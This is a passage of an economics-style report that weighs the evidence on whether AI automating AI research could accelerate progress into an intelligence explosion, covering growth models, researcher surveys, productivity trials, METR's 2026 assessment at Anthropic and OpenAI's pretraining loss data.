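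The estimates for AI rest on weaker data. Ho and Whitfill first measured research effort by counting published papers on each subject, which misses ideas borrowed from other subjects. For example, language models use residual connections, which came from work on image recognition. Research across all the relevant fields has probably grown more slowly than research on language models alone. If so, a broader count would show fewer doublings of effort for the same progress, and r would be higher. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average growth rate for algorithmic progress, so they had to assume its pace was constant.

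Erdil and colleagues found that research inputs and productivity in the American data rose together so closely (correlation 0.974) that 67 years of figures were worth only about three independent observations for estimating λ and β separately. The ratio r was much easier to estimate, assuming that research effort affects productivity at all, but the data could not rule out that λ was zero, which would mean the measured research had no effect. The companies' records are shorter and rise just as steadily, so they are unlikely to yield better estimates.

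### Counting compute as an input

Ho and Whitfill made a second estimate from the inputs of one company, OpenAI, since late 2022. They put the growth of its compute spending at 1.3 a year in natural logarithms (3.7-fold), the growth of its staff at 0.85 (2.3-fold) and the growth of algorithmic efficiency at 1.1 (3-fold). Compute receives a weight of 0.67, its estimated share of research spending:

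r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 1.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.96

That is close to 1, but it describes a period when staff and compute grew together. In a software intelligence explosion, only labour grows. If σ equals 1, (1 − γ) × r has to exceed 1, and with γ = 0.67 every estimate falls to a third of its value. The estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, the one for computer vision from 1.26 to 0.42, and the OpenAI figure to 0.32. Even the top of the range for language models falls from 3.21 to 1.07, just above the threshold.

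Forethought also assumes that σ equals 1 but arrives at 1.2 after allowing for compute. Davidson and Houlden began with the computer vision estimate of 1.4 and adjusted it in five steps:

| Reason for the adjustment | r after it |
|---|---|
| Better training also makes models more capable, not just cheaper | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning and other improvements after pretraining | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
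| Researchers can no longer look for methods that suit ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as the easiest improvements run out | 1.2 |

Davidson and Houlden cut the returns by a quarter to account for the halt in the growth of experiment compute, whereas Ho and Whitfill cut them by two thirds. If Davidson and Houlden had used the larger cut and kept their other steps in proportion, their result would have been about 0.5 instead of 1.2. If Ho and Whitfill had doubled their language-model figure for gains in capability and raised it for improvements after pretraining, as Davidson and Houlden did, it would have risen from 0.63 to about 1.8.

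Little data supports either set of adjustments. Davidson and Houlden based the first doubling on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity, and they justify the cut from 4 to 3 mostly by judgement. Ho and Whitfill's weight of 0.67 depends on the same assumption as the statistical estimates of σ, that companies choose the cheapest mix of chips and people.

### Capability and efficiency as separate requirements

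All the models so far treat research labour as a single quantity, so enough copies of a weak AI can replace a strong one. In October 2026 Tadepalli objected that this is implausible for AI research, because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would outperform Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli's model divides AI research into many tasks. *Capability* is the share of tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency* is the amount of work AI does per unit of compute on those tasks. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 (taken from Epoch AI's GATE model), which means that slow progress on some tasks holds back research as a whole.

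Gains in AI efficiency alone cannot sustain growth, because people still have to do the remaining tasks. Suppose AI can do half the tasks and its efficiency at them grows without limit. If the company moves all its researchers to the other half, its output rises to at most 0.5^(−1/(1 − 0.61)), or about 5.9 times what the people achieved without AI. Raising AI's share of the tasks to 90 percent would raise the limit to about 370 times.

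Growth stalls if AI only learns to do more tasks, because this doesn't add AI labour. Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to run AI that does the work of another 1,000. However many tasks the AI learns, total output can't exceed that of 2,000 researchers, because the company is spreading the same compute over more tasks. Efficiency gains let the same chips run more AI workers, much as population growth adds workers to an economy.

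A software intelligence explosion therefore requires both kinds of returns to exceed 1. Each return is a growth rate divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Tadepalli measures research inputs by staff at the leading companies and puts their growth at about 2.4-fold a year, or 0.86 in natural logarithms.

For efficiency, Tadepalli took a weighted average of four published rates. Half the weight went to the fall in inference costs for open-weight models, 1.17 a year. The rest went equally to three studies of training efficiency, with rates of 0.99, 0.92 and 0.09. This gives 0.92 a year, or 2.5-fold:

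efficiency returns = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

For capability, Tadepalli used METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, a growth rate of 1.93 a year. Only software's 46 percent share of that growth counts. The final ingredient is how research work divides into long and short tasks. From METR's tasks, Tadepalli estimated that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that still requires people, which corresponds to an exponent of 1.31:

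capability returns = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.45

Both conditions hold at these values, though the efficiency condition only just holds. Tadepalli then drew all six inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges meant to cover the published evidence.

| | Central value | 95 percent interval | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
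| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

An explosion occurs in 49 percent of the draws. In another 37 percent, capability improves fast enough for one but efficiency doesn't. Efficiency is the lower of the two in 80 percent of all draws. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent as the probability of an explosion. The ranking of the two limits is more robust because it doesn't depend on where the threshold lies.

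Learning the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning the other five inputs together would remove only 24 percent. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth. The result therefore depends heavily on which sources are averaged to estimate that rate. Efficiency returns would be 1.36 with the inference rate alone, but about 0.1 with the rate of 0.09, which counts only gains that don't depend on larger training runs. The lower figure may be more relevant when the stock of chips is fixed, although it comes from training rather than inference and relies on experiments with small models.

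The estimate of 3.45 for capability returns is uncertain. Only 15 of the tasks with measured lengths took people more than four hours, and none took more than 18.5 hours, while much research takes weeks or months. When Tadepalli fitted the distribution from one hour upwards instead of four, the exponent fell from 1.31 to 0.52, which would lower capability returns to about 1.4.

This model includes compute only for inference. It sets no limit on experiment compute or training compute, so the 49 percent describes what AI labour could achieve if neither held it back. On Ho and Whitfill's figures, counting experiment compute as well as staff would raise the growth of research inputs from 0.86 to 1.15 a year and lower efficiency returns to 0.8. Tadepalli includes 1.15 only as the upper end of the range for research inputs.

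The model also leaves out possibilities that could make an explosion faster. It treats AI with better research judgement than any human as only an efficiency gain on one task, and it never lets AI automate research completely. Tadepalli still concludes that a government trying to prevent an explosion should target efficiency, since returns only 6 percent lower would be enough at the central estimate. But the interval around that estimate runs from 0.45 to 2.52, which is too wide to show reliably whether such a small reduction would be enough.

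### Is the loop already strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues tested whether AI had reached this point by September 2026. They traced one pass through the feedback loop, from algorithms to capability to research effort and back to algorithms. If a 1 percent rise in efficiency leads, through the loop, to a further rise of more than 1 percent, progress keeps accelerating on its own.

They took r to be about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. In Epoch AI's data, a tenfold increase in effective compute raises a model's ECI score by about 15 points. For the feedback loop to sustain itself, those 15 points have to raise research effort tenfold, or about 15 percent per point.

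The comparison period runs from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to Claude Opus 4.8, a rise of 16 points. Engineers at Anthropic estimated that AI made them four times as productive by the end, up from little or no gain at the start. A fourfold increase over 16 points is 9 percent per point, compounded. At that rate, 15 points would raise research effort only 3.7-fold, so the loop returned about 56 percent of what it needed.

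Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is probably too high, which would make the loop even weaker. But the 9 percent is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful for research, and later points may have added more than earlier ones. The threshold is also uncertain. They cite one estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year when gains from training after pretraining are included. With research inputs still tripling, r would be 2.1 and the threshold would drop to about 7 percent per point, below the 9 percent. As in Tadepalli's model, the answer depends on how fast algorithms are improving.

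They also describe two reasons why an acceleration might not last. First, AI may improve only some of the algorithms that matter. If two processes each take half of a company's compute and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient, the total compute needed falls only from 1 to 0.505. The overall gain is slightly less than twofold, and further work on the same process would save almost no more compute. Second, other algorithms may be close to a natural limit. If the code that runs calculations on a chip already reaches half of the chip's maximum speed, it can become at most twice as fast. In either case, progress would come in what they call growth spurts.

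A spurt could also be confined to work whose results a computer can check, such as optimising code, while broader abilities improve much more slowly. Benchmarks of AI research would then show an acceleration that had little effect on the wider economy. This calculation leaves out feedback through the economy, in which income from AI pays for more chips and data, partly because Cunningham and colleagues expect that feedback to be slower.

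### Three years of progress in one

Davidson and Houlden consider a company that hands all its AI research to AI, replacing each human researcher with 30 AI systems that are equally able and think 30 times as fast. This increases research labour 900-fold while compute stays fixed. Forethought gives about a 60 percent chance that the change would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year or less, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time. The chances of compressing the same amounts of progress into four months or less are about 40 and 10 percent, respectively.

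The simulation has three main parameters. The first is the initial increase in the speed of software progress. In a simple calculation with σ equal to 1, thirty times as many researchers raise the speed only 2.8-fold, because they duplicate each other's work and share the same chips. Thinking thirty times as fast avoids the duplication and raises the speed another 5.5-fold, to about 15 times the original. Davidson and Houlden chose a more cautious median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32. The second is r, with the range from 0.4 to 3.6 given above.

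The third is how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. They estimated that training such an AI takes 10²⁸ operations, while a human brain performs roughly 10²⁴ during a lifetime of learning. They then guessed how much more efficient than a brain software could become, and settled on a total of 6 to 16 further tenfold improvements. In the simulation, r declines steadily towards zero as software approaches the limit, so with the median values progress speeds up at first and later slows down.

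The headline forecast seems to depend mostly on the first parameter. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has contributed half of recent progress, so three years of total progress require six years of software progress. A company that held a sixfold speed for a year would make that much progress without accelerating further. They treat each doubling of speed between 2 and 32 as equally likely, which gives a 60 percent chance of at least sixfold. Ten years of total progress would require a 20-fold speed, which has a 17 percent chance. The full simulation produced 57 and 18 percent, so high values of r must raise the total in some runs about as often as low values reduce it in others.

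That again points to compute as the limit. The fivefold ceiling implied by the manufacturing elasticity of 0.7 would rule out three years of progress in one at any r. Forethought acknowledges that σ is an important assumption and that the estimates involve a lot of guesswork. The simulation is cautious because it leaves out the chips a real company would go on adding. It is also generous, because less advanced AI will probably have found many of the easiest improvements before full automation arrives. The main conclusion stayed the same in a version with gradual automation.

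### Experiments that could test the models

Ho and Whitfill argue that more statistical analysis of the same historical data will add little, and that the field needs experiments. They proposed measuring how much software progress comes from better data, which Patel and Han have since tried with small models. Of their proposals, randomising researchers' compute budgets is the most directly relevant to growth models.

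Such a trial could measure the disputed weight of compute. Suppose σ is close to 1 and some teams receive four times as much compute as others with the same staff. Ignoring duplicated work, their research effort should be about 2.5 times as high if compute has a weight of 0.67, and about 1.6 times as high if its weight is 0.33. An explosion would require r above 3 in the first case, where labour has a weight of 0.33, and above 1.5 in the second, where labour has a weight of 0.67. Testing much smaller and much larger compute budgets would also show whether progress levels off when compute is scarce, as it would if σ were below 1.

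The trial would need to vary staff as well, because diminishing returns to compute alone could come from duplicated work. If doubling both staff and compute less than doubles a team's progress, the shortfall gives an estimate of λ. Even a well-run trial would reveal little about β, because ideas get harder to find over years and a trial lasts weeks or months. Estimating β still requires a long record of effort and progress in one field, like the one for chess.

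Ho and Whitfill also suggest using existing records to see whether algorithmic advances come mostly from the companies with the most compute or from the same few researchers wherever they work. This would be much cheaper than a trial but harder to interpret, since the best researchers tend to join the companies with the most chips. Researchers who move to a company with far less compute would be more informative, because the records would show whether they keep making discoveries at the same rate or stop.

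## Surveys, pay and productivity trials: is researcher time scarce?

Growth models give different estimates of how much extra research labour would add. AI researchers can say what holds up their work, and trials can measure how much time AI tools save them. The answers depend on who is asked, and on whether "researcher time" means hours of programming or hours of judgement.

### What American researchers named as their limit in 2022

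In the summer of 2022, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, asked AI researchers in the United States which resources limited their work. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. CSET had addresses for 27,172 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences and for 3,894 people in industry. Of these, 410 completed the survey and 123 answered part of it, a response rate of about 2 percent.

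| Question | Talent or researchers | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very or extremely important to the respondent's most significant project | 90% | 52% | 51% |
| First priority if the project's budget doubled | 52% | about a fifth | about a fifth |
| Strongly agree that more of it drove AI progress in the past decade | 32% | 59% | 47% |
| Strongly agree that more of it will drive progress in the next decade | 35% | 40% | 44% |

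The first row is weak evidence of scarcity, since an input can be both essential and plentiful. The budget question comes closer to identifying a binding constraint, because it asks where the next dollar would do the most good. About half of respondents would have hired researchers, programmers or engineers. Respondents had also rejected or abandoned projects for lack of people or data more often than for lack of compute, and 43 percent had never rejected one for lack of compute.

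These answers probably understate how much compute mattered, because researchers plan around what they have. One respondent described choosing projects so that a shortage of compute wouldn't block them. Such a person never has to reject a project for lack of compute, but might do quite different research with a thousand more chips. And 76 percent said they had at least sometimes revised a project because they lacked compute.

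The survey is now mainly of historical interest. It closed about four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and two thirds of respondents worked in universities. The industry respondents reported about as many chip-hours on their most compute-intensive projects as the academics did, so few of them could have been training frontier models. The respondents who used the most compute worried most about running short of it. Gelles and colleagues accept that compute was holding back the largest models. They point out that this affected only a small minority of researchers, but that minority includes the people whose work determines how fast frontier AI advances.

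Four years later, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) described a different shortage, with human attention as the bottleneck. It found that by August 2026 interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Junior positions made up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring than before, and hiring managers put more weight on autonomy and judgement and less on technical expertise and implementation. If Anthropic is typical, good judgement is still scarce even though programming time is becoming plentiful.

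### What very high pay shows

Pay is another sign that researcher time is scarce. In June 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered signing bonuses of $100 million to some of OpenAI's staff. Only a few people can get offers of that size, since a thousand such bonuses would cost twice what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026.

Such an offer shows that a company expects one person to be worth a great deal and can't quickly find or train someone equivalent. Much of that value may come from the compute the person directs. If a researcher at a company with a $50 billion compute budget finds a way to get the same results with 0.5 percent less compute, the discovery saves $250 million. At a company with a $500 million budget, it saves $2.5 million. In the standard formula for research effort, more compute raises the value of an extra researcher at any finite elasticity of substitution. One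 would therefore expect high pay after a rapid build-out of chips, and can't infer from it whether researchers and compute are substitutes or complements.

High pay doesn't show which input is scarcer either, because a company that spends its budget well gets the same benefit from the last dollar it spends on each input. A company may also pay extra for what a researcher knows about a competitor's methods, or because losing the researcher would hurt that competitor. This benefits the hiring company but doesn't add to the world's supply of research labour.

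Pay would be better evidence that researcher time is scarce if it rose for ordinary researchers as well as the most sought-after ones, and if companies that paid more then made faster progress. A widening pay gap between ordinary and sought-after researchers would instead suggest that AI is replacing routine research work and making the people who direct it more valuable, which would fit the hiring pattern at Anthropic.

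### METR's trials of AI coding tools

Surveys and pay reflect what people believe about productivity. METR tested those beliefs with a randomised trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks they meant to do on their own projects (METR, *Progress Report*, 2025). For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI tools.

Developers took 19 percent longer to complete tasks with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). Dubach (2026) notes that they believed AI had made them 20 percent faster.

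METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It recruited 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, who did more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the results in February:

| Group | Change in time per task when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

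Both follow-up intervals include zero, so the trial alone doesn't establish a speed-up. METR still thinks that a speed-up is likely and that the true effect was larger than these figures. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to refuse. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

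*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6 percent overall and 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The developers could therefore tell to some extent where AI would help, which supports METR's view that the tasks they held back would have raised the average. But 12 percent is far below a tenfold saving, and the data can't show how common tenfold savings were among those missing tasks.

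The first trial's slowdown is therefore out of date, and the follow-up covers tools that are now about a year old. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that by September 2026, staff at leading AI companies delegated core research tasks to teams of AI systems, and some delegated all their coding. It also reports that GPT-6 still failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers could complete in hours or days. Another trial of the same design would have even more trouble finding developers willing to work without AI.

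### Speed, value and the limits of staff surveys

People can work faster without producing much more value. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April about how AI affected the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but said the value of their work rose only 1.4-fold to 2-fold, depending on the wording of the question.

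METR's explanation is that people do more of the tasks that AI makes faster. A researcher who would once have made do with a simple plot may now ask for an interactive dashboard. Building the dashboard by hand would have taken days, so the time saved looks enormous, although the project hardly needed a dashboard. When Anthropic surveyed its staff in 2025, they said that 27 percent of the work they did with AI would not have been done otherwise. Some of that work may be valuable, such as an experiment nobody had time to run, but counting all the hours it would have taken by hand overstates the gain.

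Even the value figures may be too high. METR examined seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could check public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees, who knew about the first trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR recommends that AI companies ask about value instead of speed, and that they ask managers or productivity researchers rather than individual contributors.

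Staff surveys can also err in the other direction. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, found several problems with this evidence. The most pessimistic answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so the survey could not separate employees who thought the chance was 40 percent from those who thought it was zero. Employees could see from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use it to decide whether it could rule out a dangerous level of capability. Five people at first gave answers that implied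 a higher chance than "unlikely". Anthropic questioned them again, and one never gave a direct answer.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the model, but based on other evidence, including its own tests. It also objected that asking whether AI can fully replace researchers misses an important possibility. Progress could speed up enormously if AI ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the research directions.

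### Cataloguing the work task by task

Rating individual research tasks can capture partial automation. Epoch AI listed more than sixty tasks in six categories and rated each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. Anthropic now reports its own automation levels in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that AI at least collaborates on more than 90 percent of Anthropic's research and development work and leads 26 percent of it, so a person leads and AI collaborates on roughly two thirds. AI works fully autonomously on none of the subsets that Anthropic measured.

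These shares don't show how much faster research has become. AI might lead a quarter of the work because it does most of the programming, while people still make nearly every decision about what to try. Anthropic published only totals. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* recommends reporting each category separately and flagging any line of research in which AI leads every task.

*ZGCM-1* (2026), a smaller developer's report on an open model for mathematics and search, gives more detail. Nine core contributors rated AI's role in 11 categories of work on a five-level scale. Running experiments and deploying models reached level 4, at which AI works independently towards goals that people set. Designing model architectures and learning algorithms was at level 2, at which AI follows procedures that people specify, and no rating in those categories exceeded level 3. Nine people judging their own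 project is a small sample, but the pattern matches Anthropic's hiring. AI has taken over more of the work of carrying out research than of making the decisions behind it.

### Why faster tasks need not mean faster research

How much a faster step speeds up a whole project depends on how much of the total time that step used to take. By *Amdahl's law*, if a step takes a share p of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the whole project becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast. Dubach puts writing code at 25 to 35 percent of software development. Doubling its speed would therefore make development only 14 to 21 percent faster, and even instant coding would make it only 33 to 54 percent faster.

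AI researchers also have to wait for experiments to run. In a hypothetical 20-day project, they might spend 8 days writing code, 2 reviewing it, 4 planning and interpreting experiments, and 6 waiting while the experiments run.

| What changes | Days for the project | Speed-up | Share of time spent waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 1 | 30% |
| Coding becomes 10 times as fast | 12.8 | 1.6 | 47% |
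| The same, but review takes twice as long | 14.8 | 1.4 | 41% |
| Everything except waiting becomes 10 times as fast | 7.4 | 2.7 | 81% |
| Everything except waiting becomes instant | 6 | 3.3 | 100% |

The third row resembles what happened at Anthropic, where reviewing code became the constraint as Claude wrote more of it, according to The Next Web. Counting the code written would not have shown this. Epoch AI found that on a small but growing share of days, contributors to OpenAI's Codex project produced code that would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. That is good evidence of faster coding, but the contributors' other work may have sped up much less.

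The table counts waiting as lost time, but a researcher can start a second project while the first one's experiments run. If projects overlap perfectly, only the 14 days of their own work on each one limit how many a researcher can take on. If AI cuts those 14 days to 1.4, the researcher can take on ten times as many projects, but those projects need ten times as many experiments. If the company's chips were already busy, the extra experiments wait in a queue and no more finish than before. The shortage is then of compute rather than researcher time, and research speeds up only if the company buys more chips or its researchers learn more from each experiment.

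Amdahl's law also assumes that every project needs its steps in fixed proportions. Researchers can change the mix, for example by writing more careful tests so that fewer long runs fail. Tadepalli's model allows for some of this, so its cap when AI does half the tasks is 5.9-fold, well above the 2-fold cap under Amdahl's law.

Estimates for a real company, Anthropic, differ just as widely. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall rate of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this as staff working about 40 times as fast, and argues that this is far too high. Redwood's own guess is 5 times, and it puts the figure implied by a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, at about 8. If progress rises as a fixed power of staff speed,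 making every researcher twice as fast would speed up progress by 14 percent using the figure of 40, 26 percent using 8 and 35 percent using 5. On all three estimates, researcher time limits progress to some extent, but doubling it gives much less than double the progress.

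## Measurements inside AI companies in 2026

Between August and October 2026, Anthropic let METR staff work inside the company and study how fast its models were improving. In November OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, and in December Anthropic published its own loss curve. These records cover a year in which AI took over much of the work of carrying out research, so they are useful for testing whether a shortage of compute stops extra research labour from speeding up progress.

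### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks at the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. The team did not test the unreleased models itself. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

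Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The public part of the case is based on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A model that Anthropic never released is dated from when most employees could first use it, so internal and public models can be placed on the same timeline. In METR's main analysis, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, at roughly 29 points a year compared with 15.

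| Analysis of the scores | Growth since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The range from 1.1 to 2.9 is a better guide to the uncertainty than the interval. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and not the choice of which models to include. The estimate also changes with the assumed distribution of task difficulty, and METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. METR suggests that the lower figure of 1.4 may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

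If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow before late 2025, a return to its usual pace would look like an acceleration. Anthropic's models also now score near the maximum on many of its benchmarks, which makes recent gains harder to measure.

A lasting change in pace seems likely, but it could be well short of a doubling. Some readers suspected only a single jump, caused by the arrival of the larger Mythos models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers that a fair reading of the public models alone, but argues that the internal models rule it out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos fits quite well if the slope also becomes 1.63 times as steep afterwards.

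Anthropic's own figures support the same conclusion. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

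### The evidence that Anthropic withheld

The terms of access allowed Anthropic to redact anything that wasn't already public. METR writes that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did this because the details could speed up other developers. The redacted material includes intermediate measures of training, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR adds that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to put it together.

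*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of specific bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether METR found that researchers could manage with few extra chips, or only that Anthropic had contracts for all the chips they would need. Compute would be a weak limit on research in the first case, but in the second it could be a very strong one that Anthropic had paid to relieve.

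Even if the conclusion is correct, one input could still be limiting progress. Progress can keep accelerating while an increase in one input, such as compute for experiments, would help more than an increase in any other.

METR also disclosed some reasons to doubt its independence. It noted that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

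### From a doubling of progress to a tenfold speed-up of researchers

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Training compute kept growing and presumably contributed as much progress as before, but the additional progress came from something else.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but calls that figure substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors played a large role in late 2025. Staff at Anthropic disagreed with each other. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI could not yet, on its own, make very significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers described early signs that this might change.

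*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains step by step why a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Capability depends on training compute and on algorithms. Suppose each contributed half of the old pace of progress, and training compute keeps growing at the same rate. For the overall pace to double, algorithms have to improve three times as fast, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the acceleration and AI's share of it.

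Better algorithms come from research labour and experiment compute. If the two have equal weight and σ is 1, progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to rise four- to ninefold. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the company needs still more labour to keep the new pace. Cotra's guess for October 2026 is about tenfold, as if every researcher did ten days of work each day.

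Informal polls at Anthropic gave a similar figure. Employees voted with emoji reactions on Slack and said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treats this as very loose evidence, for the same reasons that other staff surveys are unreliable. Output figures have similar problems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain.

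In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) disputes METR's 80 percent figure. If AI makes researchers faster, the company has a strong incentive to give them more compute to test their ideas. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI raises effective labour by some factor and Anthropic raises research compute by the same factor, labour accounts for 55 percent of the extra progress. Applying this to METR's figure would reduce AI's share from 80 percent to about 44 percent, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that it is below half.

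METR's finding about training compute does not refute this objection, because a company can expand its experiments faster without doing the same for its final training runs. If Tadepalli is right, AI labour still started the acceleration, but the gains were as large as they were only because Anthropic could add chips at the same time, and a developer with a fixed stock of chips would have gained less. Yearly figures for Anthropic's experiment compute would settle the question.

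### OpenAI's loss record

OpenAI scored all 13 models in its record on the same held-out text, taken from the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results, leaving out one internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. This means that the probability a model gives to the correct next token, on a geometric average, rose by about 2 percent a year before the change and by about 17 percent a year after it.

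If the usual scaling laws hold, effective compute must have started growing more than seven times as fast for the decline in loss to become seven times as steep. Under those laws, each doubling of effective compute removes a fixed share of the remaining gap between the loss and its floor, so each doubling lowers the loss by less than the one before. With steady growth in effective compute, the decline should have flattened out.

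That comparison depends on a very slow baseline. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar losses, and dates the recent improvement in OpenAI's pretraining to GPT-5.3. OpenAI had already reached that loss by early 2025 with GPT-4.5, an unusually large model, but its regular models matched it only in 2026.

Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be a measurement artefact, and OpenAI concedes that the held-out data set is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction the change would make progress before 2026 look slower than it was, but it could not produce a bend two years later. Mowshowitz doubts that the bend is an artefact.

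Kaplan published Anthropic's curve in response. It also shows loss falling over time, but the two companies use different test data and tokenizers, so their loss levels can't be compared. Kaplan values loss as a research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he objects that it leaves out RL, so a company could double its pace by improving RL without any change in loss.

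The opposite seems to have happened at OpenAI. Its models' loss broke from its trend in 2026, but the ECI did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a hypothesis from METR researchers that could explain this gap, which is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A reasoning model's score depends partly on how much it gains from working at length on a problem. If OpenAI's newer models start from a better base but gain less from additional reasoning, their loss can improve much faster than their scores.

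### Delayed work at OpenAI and Anthropic

Both accelerations have rival explanations in which AI assistance plays little part.

In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) proposes that a backlog of pretraining work at OpenAI arrived all at once. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman described a model code-named Spud, which appeared around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. On this account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied the improvements its staff had built up in the meantime, and used chips that it had been unable to put into larger pretraining runs. Outsiders think a very large run takes three to four months, so the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 were long enough for another one.

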